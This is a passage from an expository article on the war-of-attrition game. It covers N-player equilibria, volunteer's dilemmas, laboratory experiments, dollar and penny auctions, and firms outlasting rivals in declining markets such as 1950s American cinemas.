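If k is 2 or more, Ann has almost no chance of winning a prize by staying slightly longer, because k rivals would have to leave within the same short time. She therefore compares only costs. If she leaves now, the contest needs k − 1 more exits. For some tiny δ, her rivals then take δT<sub>k−1</sub>′(x) to reach the point at which those with value x + δ are leaving, and she pays c per minute meanwhile. If she stays, reaching that point takes δT<sub>k</sub>′(x), and she pays 1 per minute. Her position afterwards is the same, so she is indifferent if T<sub>k</sub>′(x) = cT<sub>k−1</sub>′(x). Repeating this step gives

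T<sub>k</sub>′(x) = c<sup>k−1</sup> N x f(x) / [1 − F(x)].

Suppose three firms value a monopoly at $3, $6 and $8. Each firm's value was equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, and each firm loses $1 for every minute it keeps fighting. The contest then goes as follows.

| Cost per minute after leaving | $3 firm leaves (minutes) | $6 firm leaves (minutes) | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (limit) | 0 | 2.60 | $5.19 |
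| $0.10 | 0.06 | 2.65 | $5.62 |
| $0.50 | 0.28 | 2.88 | $7.34 |
| $1 | 0.57 | 3.16 | $9.49 |

### Why the weakest leave at once

As c falls to zero, the time it takes for the field to shrink to N + 1 contestants also falls to zero. In the limit, the K − 1 contestants with the lowest values leave immediately, and the remaining N + 1 compete for the N prizes.

Klemperer (2000), in *Why Every Economist Should Learn Some Auction Theory*, gives the intuition. Suppose Ann plans to leave in six seconds, waiting that long will cost her ten cents, and each rival has a 1 per cent chance of leaving before then. Against one rival, a 1 per cent chance of a $10 prize is worth ten cents, so she breaks even. Against two, she wins only if both leave, and that chance of about 1 in 10,000 is worth a tenth of a cent, so she should leave now. She should have left six seconds earlier for the same reason, and so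 on back to the start.

Immediate sorting is the limit of the symmetric equilibria as c approaches zero. It cannot literally happen, because each firm knows only its own value and the weakest has no time to discover that it is the weakest. When c is exactly zero, the game has no symmetric equilibrium. Klemperer notes that other small changes to the game lead to the same limit, such as letting firms leave only at closely spaced moments.

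Revenue equivalence gives a shorter route to the result. As in the sealed version, three firms with values spread evenly from $0 to $10 should spend a total of $5 on average, which is the average of the second-highest value. The theorem also applies from the moment when only the two strongest firms remain. From then on, they should spend, on average, the lower of their two values, which is the second-highest of the original three and so also averages $5. This accounts for all the expected spending, so the third firm must have dropped out immediately.

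The argument assumes that a symmetric equilibrium exists, so Klemperer treats it as a way of finding the result and not as a full proof. He recalls that many people had expected the many-player game to resemble the two-player game, only with messier formulas.

### Disputes over a technical standard

When c is 1, the number of exits still to come drops out of the formula, and a contestant with value x leaves at

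T(x) = N ∫ z f(z) / [1 − F(z)] dz, with z running from the lowest value L to x.

This quitting time depends neither on K nor on what the other contestants have done so far. Ann keeps paying until the contest ends, even after she leaves, so leaving slightly later affects her only if her exit ends the contest. She can therefore plan as if it will. A firm that values its own standard at $6 gives up after 3.16 minutes whether it has two rivals or nine.

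More rivals still make the dispute longer, because it lasts until the firm with the second-highest value gives up. With values spread evenly from $0 to $10, it lasts 3.3 minutes on average with three firms and 11.1 minutes with ten. Every firm pays until the dispute ends, so their combined losses average $10 with three firms and $111 with ten. If firms stopped paying when they gave up, those averages would be $5 and $8.18. Revenue equivalence fails here because a firm with the lowest possible value no longer breaks even. It gives up at once but must keep paying while the others fight.

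Three firms would do much better to draw lots, since the winner would then gain $5 on average at no cost. The dispute gives the prize to the firm that values it most, which raises the winner's average value to $7.50. But the three firms together lose $10 during the dispute, so in total they end up $2.50 worse off than if there had been no prize to fight over.

### Collecting votes for an unpopular bill

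*The Generalized War of Attrition* also applies the model to politics. Suppose a bill is necessary but unpopular, and everyone suffers until it passes. Each politician hopes that enough colleagues will publicly support it to make their own vote unnecessary. The K politicians who support the bill concede, and the N who never have to commit themselves win the prizes.

Take a committee of five, whose members would each pay between $0 and $10 to avoid supporting the bill, with every amount equally likely. Delay costs each of them $1 a day. With c equal to 1, the formula gives these waits:

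| Votes needed | Members who can avoid voting for it | Wait of a member who would pay $5 to avoid it (days) | Average time to pass (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the bill needs more votes, fewer members can avoid voting for it, so each holds out for less time. But the committee also has to wait for members who are more reluctant, and up to four votes this effect is larger, so the bill takes longer to pass. If all five must agree, nobody can gain by leaving it to the others, and the bill passes at once. This assumes that every member prefers the bill to further delay. A member who opposed it could block it for ever.

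### When everyone's value is public

J. Haigh and Chris Cannings had found a similar kind of sorting in 1989, in a contest where nobody has private information. Helgesson and Wennberg (2012), in *The N-Player War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players*, restate their model. There are n identical players and n prizes, V<sub>1</sub> < V<sub>2</sub> < … < V<sub>n</sub>. The first to leave takes the smallest prize, the next takes the second smallest, and the players who remain choose new waiting times after each exit. In round j, the unique ESS is an exponential distribution with mean

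(n − j)(V<sub>j+1</sub> − V<sub>j</sub>).

A player who outlasts one more rival can leave at the start of the next round with V<sub>j+1</sub> instead of V<sub>j</sub>. In round j, the players compete for the difference between those prizes, and the combined exit rate of each player's n − j rivals must be high enough to keep that player indifferent between staying and leaving.

Suppose three animals compete, with third, second and first place worth 0, 4 and 10. In the first round, each plans to wait 8 minutes on average, and the first to leave does so after an average of 2.7 minutes. The remaining two then plan to wait 6 minutes on average, and their round lasts an average of 3 minutes. If second place is worth only 0.1, the first round lasts about four seconds on average. As the value of second place approaches zero, so does the length of the first round, leaving only two animals to fight.

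Haigh and Cannings also considered players who choose their waiting times at the start and cannot revise them. This version has a unique ESS for some sets of prizes and none for others. Helgesson and Wennberg prove that the two versions play out the same way when the number of players becomes very large. With that many players, if the prizes rise smoothly from 0 to 10, the contest lasts ten minutes, and a player who leaves after t minutes receives a prize worth t.

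These players are identical. Wang (2022), in *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information*, lets them differ, and starts with a contest in which one exit is enough and everyone else wins a prize. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl value a prize at $10, $5 and $4, and waiting costs each of them $1 a minute. If all three randomise, Ann's rivals must together leave at a rate of 1/10, Ben's at 1/5 and Carl's at 1/4. With n players, the solution is that player i leaves at the rate

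(sum of 1/v over all players) / (n − 1) − 1/v<sub>i</sub>.

Ann therefore leaves at a rate of 0.175 per minute, Ben at 0.075 and Carl at 0.025. As in the mixed equilibrium with two unequal players, the player with the most to gain is the most likely to lose. Ann is the one who leaves in 64 per cent of contests, and Carl in only 9 per cent.

With three players, though, this equilibrium may not exist. If Carl's value were $3, he would stay only if Ann and Ben together left at a rate of 1/3. But keeping Ann and Ben indifferent limits their combined rate to 1/10 + 1/5 = 0.3, even if Carl never leaves. The equation therefore gives Carl a negative rate, which is impossible. All three can fight only if Carl's value is above $3.33, so the lowest value can't be too far below the others. This problem never arises with two players, because each one's rate depends only on the other's value.

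Wang proves that when this equilibrium exists, it is the only one in which all the players might leave at any time and none has a positive chance of leaving at any single moment. Other equilibria remain, including those in which one player leaves at once because the others are prepared to wait. In the example where Carl's value is $4, he could also stay while Ann and Ben randomise, which would give him a positive average gain.

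If the contest needs K exits, Wang finds equilibria in which K − 1 players leave immediately, as in Klemperer and Bulow's model, but for a different reason. Once one exit remains, at least one remaining player expects to gain nothing from then on, so that player would have lost money by paying to get there. The players who leave early also need not be the weakest. If the players are nearly equal in strength, any K − 1 of them can leave first. In Klemperer and Bulow's model, the players with the lowest values leave first because information is private and the equilibrium is symmetric.

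### Waiting for someone else to volunteer

If the contest ends when one contestant exits and everyone else wins, it also describes a group waiting for a volunteer. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) studied this problem in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, assuming private information. Everyone in the village wants the dragon killed, but each would rather someone else did it. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1996), in *Toilet cleaning and department chairing*, studied potential volunteers who know one another's costs and benefits.

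Suppose the job is worth v to Ann and would cost her w to do. Delay reduces the present value of all payoffs at a rate r. If Ann waits a moment longer, she may save w because someone else does the job, but otherwise she delays her net gain of v − w. She is indifferent when the others volunteer at a combined rate of

r(v − w) / w.

Ann saves w, the cost of the job, if she outlasts the others, and a higher value v only increases what she loses by waiting. The higher her v, the faster the others must volunteer for her to be willing to wait. People who care more about the job therefore do it sooner, whereas in a contest over a prize, those who value it more hold out longer.

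A larger group contains more potential volunteers, but each of them has more people to wait for, so even a very large group can still lose value by waiting. In Bliss and Nalebuff's model, the members are alike except that each knows only his or her own cost of doing the job. As Li explains their result, if the job is worth 1 to everyone, the share of this value lost to waiting approaches the lowest possible cost as the group grows. If that cost is 0.2, a very large group still loses about a fifth of the value. The loss disappears only if some people might be able to do the job for almost nothing.

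### Who volunteers first?

Li lets the potential volunteers differ in their costs, their impatience and the distributions from which their private values come. The values must be independent and vary continuously, and everyone must have some chance of being "stubborn", Li's term for someone who never volunteers because the job would cost them more than it is worth to them. These assumptions give the essentially unique equilibrium mentioned earlier, in which at most one person has any chance of volunteering at the very start.

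At every moment after the start, there are at least two people who might volunteer, while others may wait for a time however much they value the job. Suppose the job costs $10 to do and payoffs lose value at a rate of 10 per cent a day. The job is worth between $0 and $40 to Ann, between $0 and $30 to Ben, and between $0 and $20 to Carl, with every amount in each range equally likely.

| Value of the job | Who might have this value | When that person volunteers |
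|---|---|---|
| More than $30 | Ann | At once |
| $25 | Ann or Ben | After 1.1 days |
| $20 | Ann, Ben or Carl | After 2.9 days |
| $15 | Ann, Ben or Carl | After 11 days |
| $10 or less | Ann, Ben or Carl | Never |

Ann volunteers at once a quarter of the time. If she doesn't, she and Ben begin to volunteer at a combined rate of 0.4 per day. Even with his highest possible value of $20, Carl is willing to wait as long as that rate is above 0.1, so he does nothing for nearly three days. This kind of delay needs at least three people. If only two were waiting and one was certain not to act for a while, the other would have no reason to wait.

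In this example, the group loses a quarter of the job's value on average, counting the 4 per cent of cases in which nobody ever does it. The loss is Ann's cost divided by her highest possible value, $10/$40. The ranges of Ben's and Carl's values do not affect it as long as they stay below hers. If Carl might value the job at up to $30, he would be more likely to volunteer early, but people with lower values would wait longer, and the two effects would cancel exactly. With other distributions, they may not. But as a group whose members have the same cost and impatience grows very large, the loss approaches the cost divided by the highest value anyone might have, whatever the distribution of values.

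When two people value the job equally, the one with the lower cost or less patience volunteers first, other things equal. If the others think Ann is more likely than Ben to value the job highly, they expect her to act soon and so wait longer, which makes waiting less attractive for her. She then volunteers before Ben would, even if the job is worth the same to both. This holds if f(v)/F(v), the density of a person's value at v given that it is no higher than v, is greater for Ann than for Ben at every relevant v. In a contest over a prize, by contrast, appearing to value the prize highly makes a rival give way.

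The stubborn types play the same role here as never-conceding types do in a two-sided contest. As time passes, anyone who has not volunteered looks more likely to be stubborn. Suppose Ann falls slightly behind the others in volunteering. They must then speed up to keep her willing to wait, but she must not speed up too, or they would no longer be willing to volunteer. She therefore falls further behind. Li proves that only one path avoids this growing imbalance. If it were certain that everyone valued the job at more than its cost, there could again be many equilibria, including some in which one person always volunteers at once.

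Li applies the model to the Golden Triangle, a drug-trafficking region on the borders of Thailand, Laos and Myanmar. In October 2011, attackers killed all 13 crew members of two Chinese cargo ships on the Mekong River there. Within months China was leading joint patrols, although the drug trade had long harmed the other three countries. In Li's reading, the attack raised the highest value that China might place on security, and so made China the country expected to act first. The sequence fits the model, but the killing of its citizens gave China a reason to act even if it had never been waiting for its neighbours to do so.

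## How do people behave when they play it for money?

In 2004, 282 people took part in an experiment at a University of Mannheim laboratory. Hörisch and Kirchkamp, who designed it, knew of no earlier experiment with a war of attrition. In nearly every session, participants played 24 contests against anonymous opponents, each for a prize of 100 points (50 euro cents). They started with 2,500 points, and the instructions told them to expect about €12 for a session of about 75 minutes.

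Everyone valued the prize equally, but players knew only their own costs. In the main version, each second cost a player between 2.2 and 4.4 points, with every amount equally likely. Most participants watched a clock and their rising cost on a screen until one of them pressed a button marked "I stop bidding". Others played a sealed version, typing the longest time they would stay, and the computer settled the contest at once. A third group played the first-price all-pay auction, also with sealed bids.

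The table compares the results with the symmetric equilibrium for bidders who care only about their average payoff. The planned waits are for a player whose cost is 3.3 points a second.

| Format | Equilibrium wait (seconds) | Actual bids | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| War of attrition, real time | 18.4 | 18% below equilibrium | 21% below |
| War of attrition, sealed | 18.4 | 8% below | 11% below |
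| First-price all-pay, sealed | 13.1 | 13% above | 4% below |

The only difference in bids too large to attribute to chance was the shortfall in the real-time version. Revenue was clearly below equilibrium in both versions of the war of attrition. The overbidding in the first-price all-pay auction could have been due to chance, but four of the five earlier experiments that Hörisch and Kirchkamp list for that auction also found overbidding.

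### Why did people give up early?

Hörisch and Kirchkamp tested whether participants who kept the same opponent for six rounds were tacitly cooperating by ending their fights quickly. In some sessions they changed opponents after every round, and bids were just as low. Participants with higher costs gave up sooner, as they should, so people were not simply confused, but most reacted to their costs less than the theory predicts.

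Risk aversion is a better candidate, because it lowers every bid in a war of attrition. But it would have to be extreme to explain the whole real-time shortfall. Hörisch and Kirchkamp use a model in which a person's caution does not depend on past winnings. In that model, someone risk-averse enough to lower their bids by 18 per cent for a 50-cent prize would also refuse a coin flip that could lose them 90 cents, no matter how much they could win. Risk aversion also can't explain why people bid less against a running clock than in a sealed contest, because the two are strategically the same game.

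Hörisch and Kirchkamp do not explain that gap, but they suggest that people may draw the wrong conclusions from seeing that a rival is still in the contest. Researchers have suggested that people make the same mistake in auctions where the price falls until somebody stops it. Bids did not move towards equilibrium or away from it as people gained practice over the 24 rounds.

### Which firm leaves the market?

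The results of a second large experiment were much closer to the theory. In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2013) tested Fudenberg and Tirole's model of two firms in a market with room for only one. At two American universities, 190 people played 20 rounds each in changing pairs. (The paper's count of 3,800 contests seems to include each one twice, once for each player.) A firm took in 100 points a second while it shared the market and 400 once it was alone. Each firm knew only its own cost per second, and each second there was a 1 per cent chance that the round would end. Players were paid for one randomly chosen round, at $1 for 3,000 points, and earned about $15 on average.

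A few firms had costs below 100, which made them never-conceding types, and the players knew how common these firms were. In half the sessions about one firm in 60 was of this type, and in the other half one in seven. For a firm with a cost of 250, the equilibrium exit time is about 30 seconds in the first case and 23 in the second.

Play did speed up when such firms were more common. Oprea and colleagues looked at the last ten rounds of each session, leaving out rounds that ended too early to test the prediction. The higher-cost firm left first in 76 per cent of these rounds and the lower-cost firm in 18 per cent; the rest ended before anyone left. When the costs were far apart, the higher-cost firm almost always left. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero, and players typically earned what they would have earned in equilibrium.

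In half the sessions, the cost was described as a loss that a firm suffered while in the market, and in the other half as income that it could earn by leaving. Loss-averse people, who mind a loss more than they like an equal gain, should quit sooner under the first description, but the players did not.

Both experiments used a running clock, so the clock alone cannot explain why the Mannheim players gave up early. Inexperience is not an obvious explanation either, because they showed no sign of improving. The presence of firms that never leave may have given the American players a clearer reason to quit at some definite point, but nobody has tested this by changing that feature alone. The good fit also covers only part of the range, because firms with low costs rarely had to reveal how long they would have stayed. This leaves little evidence about the most stubborn third of players.

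The theory does worse when it predicts that one person will give way immediately. Oprea and colleagues describe an experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2004) in which three people who knew one another's costs waited for one of them to volunteer. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, one particular player volunteers at once, but the volunteer was that player only 41 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that instant concession does not describe how people behave, even when everyone has the information needed to work out who should volunteer.

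Song and Houser (2025), in *Costly waiting in dynamic contests*, let players flee, wait or fight over three periods. When players could fight only in the last period, most of the main predictions held, but raising the cost of waiting shortened contests and prevented battles less than predicted. When they could attack at any time, battles became much more common and contests much shorter. Findings from the pure waiting game may therefore not carry over to conflicts in which either side can force a fight.

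### Do men give way to stronger opponents?

Many animals concede sooner to a rival that looks stronger. A group at Aarhus University asked whether men do the same when strength has nothing to do with the contest. Nguyen (2016), in *Formidability and human behavior*, reports an early version of the experiment with 66 men. Each player began with 225 points, worth about five US cents apiece, and lost one point for every second both stayed in. The one who stayed longer won 100 points. If neither had left after 225 seconds, they split the prize.

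Before each contest, 42 of the men looked up their anonymous opponent's body silhouette in a booklet, while the other 24 saw no silhouette. The researchers measured each man's grip, chest strength and biceps, and also had him rate his own strength. A separate test had shown that strangers could judge strength from such silhouettes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.55 between their average rating and the measured strength.

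In the first results, among men who saw silhouettes, the stronger one was more likely to win, and a difference in strength of one standard deviation went with a contest about 60 per cent shorter. Contests were longer when the weaker man's strength was greater and shorter when the stronger man's strength was greater, the pattern biologists associate with mutual assessment. None of these relationships appeared among the men who saw no silhouettes.

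But the 205 contests with silhouettes involved only 42 men, and the researchers had no earlier estimate of the effect from which to calculate how many they needed. The average lengths were also awkward for the idea that men used the silhouettes to avoid pointless fights. Contests lasted 39 seconds on average with silhouettes and 27 without. (In the symmetric equilibrium they would last 50, so both groups gave up early, like the players in Mannheim.)

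The group then ran more studies. According to the preprint, *Upper-body Strength and Conflict Resolution in Human Males*, three initial studies gave the hypothesis some support, but the final one, which was preregistered and large enough to detect the expected effect, did not. The published paper, *Do physically stronger males prevail in non-physical conflicts?* by Nguyen, Bang Petersen and colleagues, concludes that the evidence counts against the hypothesis. Rigg (2021), in *Being big and strong counts for little in non-physical conflicts, study says*, reports 375 participants. The men expected stronger-looking opponents to be more aggressive but did not play differently against them.

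The final study deserves the most weight, because its analysis was fixed before the data were seen. It also bears on Maynard Smith's conventions, since the men apparently did not use physical strength as a cue for settling contests without a fight, though it seems a natural one. But a silhouette in a booklet is a weak stand-in for a large man in the same room, so the result may not hold for people who meet face to face.

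### Selling a dollar for more than a dollar

The dollar auction, the best-known game of this family, is older than Maynard Smith's. The economist Martin Shubik described it in 1971. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, with bids usually rising in steps of five cents. The two highest bidders both pay what they bid, but only the highest gets the dollar. Everyone else pays nothing.

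Bidders in the dollar auction take turns, unlike the two sides in a war of attrition. The leader can wait at no extra cost while the runner-up decides whether to raise. The winner also pays their own bid rather than the loser's, though the two bids are only one step apart if nobody raises by more than the minimum. And because only the top two bidders pay, a third person can watch for free and join later.

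*Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (Conversable Economist, 2011) explains how the bidding passes a dollar. Suppose Ann has bid 95 cents and Ben has bid $1. If Ann stops, she loses 95 cents, but if she bids $1.05 and wins, she loses only five cents. Ben then faces the same choice. Shubik recommended playing with a large crowd at a lively party, where people tend not to start calculating until at least two of them have bid.

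Ann can keep bidding without committing the sunk cost fallacy, because her choice is whether to add ten cents for a chance at a dollar. This is worthwhile if Ben is at least 10 per cent likely to stop. The two-person contest has an equilibrium in which, after a first bid of five cents, whoever is behind gives up with a probability of exactly 10 per cent at each turn. The seller then collects 95 cents on average. Even though neither bidder makes a mistake, the top bid passes a dollar about 12 per cent of the time, and the two payments together exceed a dollar in about 35 per cent of auctions.

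Rational bidders cannot lose money on average. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, prove that no subgame perfect equilibrium of Shubik's original game earns the seller more than a dollar on average, although Shubik had conjectured otherwise. They also find equilibria with three active bidders, in which the one in third place repeatedly outbids the other two. All three then keep some of the gain, whereas competition between two bidders can use it all up. A few stories of dollars sold at a large profit therefore prove little about irrationality. One would have to show that sellers profit on average, and party games with a willing crowd are poor evidence for that.

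Barry O'Neill found a very different solution in 1986 by assuming that both bidders have limited budgets and know each other's limit. Suppose each has $2.50. Nobody can top a bid of $2.50, so a bidder who has reached $1.55 would answer any challenge by jumping to $2.50, because the jump adds 95 cents to her bid and wins a dollar. Her rival therefore has no reason to challenge a bid of $1.55. By the same reasoning, a bidder at 60 cents would answer any challenge by jumping to $1.55. So Ann should open with 60 cents and Ben should stay out, which leaves her with a profit of 40 cents.

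A small change in the bidders' budgets can greatly change the winning bid. If each bidder has $2.85, counting back in steps of 95 cents gives an opening bid of 95 cents. If each has five cents more, the right opening bid is five cents. O'Neill's solution shows that the rules do not force anyone into a ruinous fight, but bidders can follow it only if they know each other's budgets. Few people would do the calculation during a game, and real bidders rarely know a rival's limit so precisely. Without that knowledge, the auction is much closer to a war of attrition.

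### Penny auctions

Websites such as Swoopo turned a similar game into a business. In a penny auction, bidders pay a nonrefundable fee for each bid. Each bid raises the price by a small amount, often a penny, and restarts a short countdown. If the countdown runs out, the last bidder buys the item at the current price. A camera may sell for a few dollars while the losers' fees add up to far more than the camera is worth.

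Suppose a bid costs $1, the item is worth $50 to everyone and the winner pays nothing further. A bid wins only if nobody follows it, so bidders are indifferent about bidding when each bid has a 1/50, or 2 per cent, chance of being the last. Once bidding has started, it should therefore continue for 50 bids on average, and the seller should collect $50. More generally, the probability that a bid is the last is the fee divided by the difference between the item's value and its current price. This is the hazard rate of Maynard Smith's exponential mixture, with bids in place of minutes. Here, too, individual auctions should vary widely, with the seller collecting more than $100 for the $50 item in 13 per cent of them.

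Ned Augenblick tested this prediction in *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (2016), using records of about 166,000 auctions. In equilibrium the sellers should have broken even on average, but their profit margin averaged more than 50 per cent. With that many auctions, luck cannot explain the difference.

Augenblick's explanation is that bidders become less willing to stop as their fees accumulate. As this implies, he found that auctions begin roughly as the theory predicts, but the longer they continue, the further their chance of ending falls below the prediction. A falling hazard rate alone would not be convincing evidence, because it could also arise if bidders valued the prize differently and the keenest stayed longest. But bidders can usually buy the same camera in a shop, so keenness should not lead them to spend more on average than the shop charges.

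Platt, Price and Tappen (2013) suggest instead that bidders overspend because some of them enjoy risk. A penny auction, like a lottery, offers a small chance of a large bargain. If bidders in the example were willing to pay $1 for a 1.5 per cent chance of the $50 item, the seller would collect about $67 on average. A taste for risk would raise spending from the start, while the sunk cost fallacy should have its largest effect late in the auction. The risk explanation also fits poorly with the Mannheim experiment, where people gave up too early. But the participants may differ, since a penny-auction site attracts people who like the gamble, while a university laboratory pays students to turn up.

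Byers, Mitzenmacher and Zervas (2010) show that bidders could also overspend because they misjudge the number of rivals. Suppose each bidder in the example thinks there are ten rivals and bids just often enough to leave a 2 per cent chance that none of the ten will respond. If there are really twelve, that chance falls to 0.9 per cent, and the seller collects about $109 on average. This can happen even if no bidder cares about past spending or enjoys risk. People on a website can't easily see how many others are watching, so mistakes of this size are plausible. Brünner, Reiner, Natter and Skiera (2019) offer another explanation, based on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses and give small probabilities too much weight.

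These explanations can all be true, and the timing of the overspending is the best evidence that sunk costs play a role. The overspending persists because players learn slowly. Augenblick found that they corrected their mistakes only gradually with experience, and a site can remain profitable as long as new customers replace those who have learned to stay away.

### Auctions for charity

If the proceeds go to a good cause, overspending is less of a problem, and making losers pay also has an advantage. In an ordinary charity auction, outbidding a rival cancels the rival's gift, so people who care about the charity are less eager to win. When losers pay as well, the charity gets the rival's money either way. *How (Not) to Raise Money* (Goeree et al., 2005) showed that all-pay formats should therefore raise more than ordinary ones.

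Some fundraisers use bucket auctions, which closely resemble a war of attrition and which Carpenter, Holmes and Matthews studied in 2014. People pass a bucket round and must add a little money each time to stay in, and the last one left wins the prize. Laboratory experiments suggest that formats with small repeated payments raise more for charity than those with a single sealed bid. The opposite happened in Mannheim, where people spent less when they could watch their costs rise. The results may differ because the Mannheim players paid automatically until they pressed a button to stop, whereas a charity bidder has to decide to pay each time, and each payment is also a gift.

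## Does it explain how long firms stay in a losing market?

Borders, an American bookshop chain, lost money from 2006 until it went bankrupt in 2011. Online booksellers, especially Amazon, were taking its customers, yet Borders still had 511 superstores in 2009, down from 528 in 2005. Its main rival, Barnes & Noble, faced the same competition. Almost 70 per cent of the two chains' stores overlapped, so each could expect to pick up many of the other's customers if the other closed. Takahashi (2013), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, suggests that the two chains were trying to outlast each other.

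Economists describe a losing market as one in which two firms lose money together but either would profit alone. A firm concedes by leaving, its losses until then are the cost of waiting, and the prize is the profit of the firm that remains. If demand is declining, the prize shrinks the longer both firms stay.

### Reasoning back from the end of the market

If demand keeps falling, each firm has a date after which it would lose money even as the only firm left in the market. In *Exit* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1985), these dates determine which firm leaves first. The firms in the model differ in size but have the same unit costs, and each must either run at full capacity or close.

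Suppose a large firm has three plants and a small firm has two. Each plant's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, is 5 minus the number of plants in the market, minus the number of years from now. If all five plants stay open, they break even today and lose money from then on. If the other firm left, the large firm would make money for two years, and the small firm for three.

The large firm will leave by year two, because after that it would lose money even without a rival. The small firm, if it is still there, then earns $0.5 million per plant during the third year. It would lose the same amount by waiting from year 1.73 to year two, so from year 1.73 onwards it will not give up. The large firm therefore has no reason to stay beyond year 1.73. The small firm would then have the market to itself for longer, so it is willing to stay from year 1.18 onwards. Repeating the argument once more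 shows that the small firm is willing to stay from the start, so the large firm leaves at once. Ben left at the start of a contest with a deadline for the same reason.

The large firm leaves first because its own output would hold down the price even if it had the market to itself. But large firms may have lower costs, and a big enough cost advantage reverses the result. In this example, each of the large firm's plants would have to cost over $1 million a year less to run, which is as much as a plant gains when another closes. Ghemawat and Nalebuff's own numerical examples also suggest that the advantage may have to be surprisingly large.

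Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1990) argue in *The Devolution of Declining Industries* that large firms also cut back first if they can reduce capacity gradually. When the large firm in the example closes a plant, its two other plants each gain $1 million a year. If the small firm closes one, it has only one other plant to benefit. The large firm therefore shrinks until it is the same size as its rival.

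*Exit from Declining Industries* (Lieberman, 1990) compared these predictions with data on 30 chemical products. Most of the firms that left were small, and small plants closed more often, as we would expect if they cost more to run per unit of output. But after allowing for plant size, large firms with several plants were more likely to close individual plants. This fits the model of gradual cuts better than the model in which the largest firm leaves altogether.

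The 1985 model does not explain why a firm like Borders would lose money for years. In the model, the large firm leaves as soon as the losses begin, because both firms know which one would outlast the other.

### When each firm knows only its own costs

*A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) models two firms that don't know each other's costs. Each becomes more pessimistic the longer its rival stays. This can produce long fights even if demand is constant.

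The simplified version that Oprea and colleagues used in their experiment shows how. Suppose two bookshops in a town each take in $100,000 a year, and either would take in $200,000 if the other closed. Each knows its own yearly cost, but only that its rival's is equally likely to be anything from $90,000 to $210,000. Both discount future money at 10 per cent a year.

A shop with a cost of $150,000 loses $50,000 a year while it shares the town with a rival. If the rival leaves, the shop will earn $50,000 a year for ever, which is worth $500,000 today. It should therefore stay as long as the rival's hazard rate is above 10 per cent a year.

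More generally, let C(t) be the cost of a shop that leaves at time t, L the lowest possible cost, D the revenue of a shop that shares the market, M the revenue of a shop alone, and r the discount rate. C falls over time, because the shops with the highest costs leave first. A rival that is still there has a cost between L and C, so its hazard rate is −C′/(C − L). The shop that is about to leave must find its loss equal to its expected gain:

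C − D = [−C′ / (C − L)] × (M − C) / r.

A shop with a cost of M or more leaves immediately, because it could not make money even alone. The equation therefore starts at C(0) = M and determines when the other shops leave. The table also covers costs from $50,000 to $250,000, a range that would let more shops survive while sharing the town.

| Yearly cost | Yearly loss while sharing | Exit if 1 shop in 12 could survive sharing | Exit if 1 shop in 4 could |
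|---|---|---|---|
| $180,000 | $80,000 | After 0.2 years | After 0.2 years |
| $150,000 | $50,000 | After 2.6 years | After 1.7 years |
| $120,000 | $20,000 | After 18.0 years | After 9.3 years |
| Below $100,000 | None | Never | Never |

In the first case, a rival still in the market after 2.6 years has a cost of at most $150,000. By then, the chance that it will never leave has doubled from one in 12 to one in six.

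Shops that never need to leave make the equilibrium unique, as the never-conceding types did in earlier examples. But these shops are ordinary businesses with low costs, so we don't have to assume anyone is irrational.

Unlike Ghemawat and Nalebuff's model, this one allows both firms to lose money for years, and the firm with the higher cost always leaves first. It predicted behavior well in laboratory experiments, but the experimenters knew each player's cost. Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to infer costs from when firms leave.

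### American cinemas and the arrival of television

Takahashi did this for American cinemas. In 1950, fewer than one household in ten had a television, but by 1960 almost nine in ten did. Cinema attendance fell sharply. Nearly all cinemas had a single screen, so they could not cut capacity and had to bear the losses or close. Owners could easily see how many people went to a rival cinema, but not what it paid in rent or earned from selling refreshments.

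Takahashi used industry yearbooks to follow 9,768 cinemas from 1949 to 1955, in 2,606 counties with ten or fewer cinemas each. About 19 per cent closed. The rate was 9.5 per cent where there was one cinema, 13.7 per cent where there were two and 15.1 per cent where there were three.

To analyse these closures, Takahashi extended Fudenberg and Tirole's model to more than two firms. In this version, a closure raises the profits of the remaining cinemas, and none of them leaves until demand has fallen far enough for the one with the highest costs to start losing money again.

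Takahashi had to separate the effects of television, competition and waiting. The number of cinemas in each county before the decline indicated how much competitors reduced one another's profits. Closures of cinemas without competitors showed how television affected demand, since television spread faster in some counties than in others. Closures in the remaining counties, especially how early they happened, then helped measure the effect of waiting. Takahashi chose values for the model's 15 parameters that made the simulated cinemas match the real ones as closely as possible on 28 measures, such as the closure rate in counties with two cinemas.

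On average, cinemas closed 2.7 years later than they would have if someone had chosen the closing dates to maximise their joint profits. The published version, Takahashi (2015), gives the same figure. Most of this delay, 96.3 per cent in the 2013 paper, came before the cinemas started losing money, so it was not a war of attrition in the strict sense. To maximise joint profits, some cinemas should close while they still cover their costs, because their customers would go to the others. An owner who ignores this benefit to rivals stays open until the cinema starts losing money.

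The other 3.7 per cent is the time cinemas stayed open at a loss because they did not know their rivals' costs and hoped to outlast them. It averaged about five weeks, or eight weeks in counties with two cinemas. In the median county, the whole delay cost cinemas 4.9 per cent of their profits, but the part due to private information cost only about 0.2 per cent.

These fights were probably so short partly because outlasting a competitor brought little gain. Takahashi estimates that a typical cinema with one competitor earned only about 15 per cent less than it would have earned alone. Falling demand also increased the losses from waiting and left the winner less time to profit from being alone. When Takahashi simulated the same counties with constant demand, cinemas that eventually closed stayed open at a loss for just over a year on average, and for 1.8 years in counties with two cinemas.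 Disputes over technical standards may be closer to the constant-demand simulation, because demand need not be falling.

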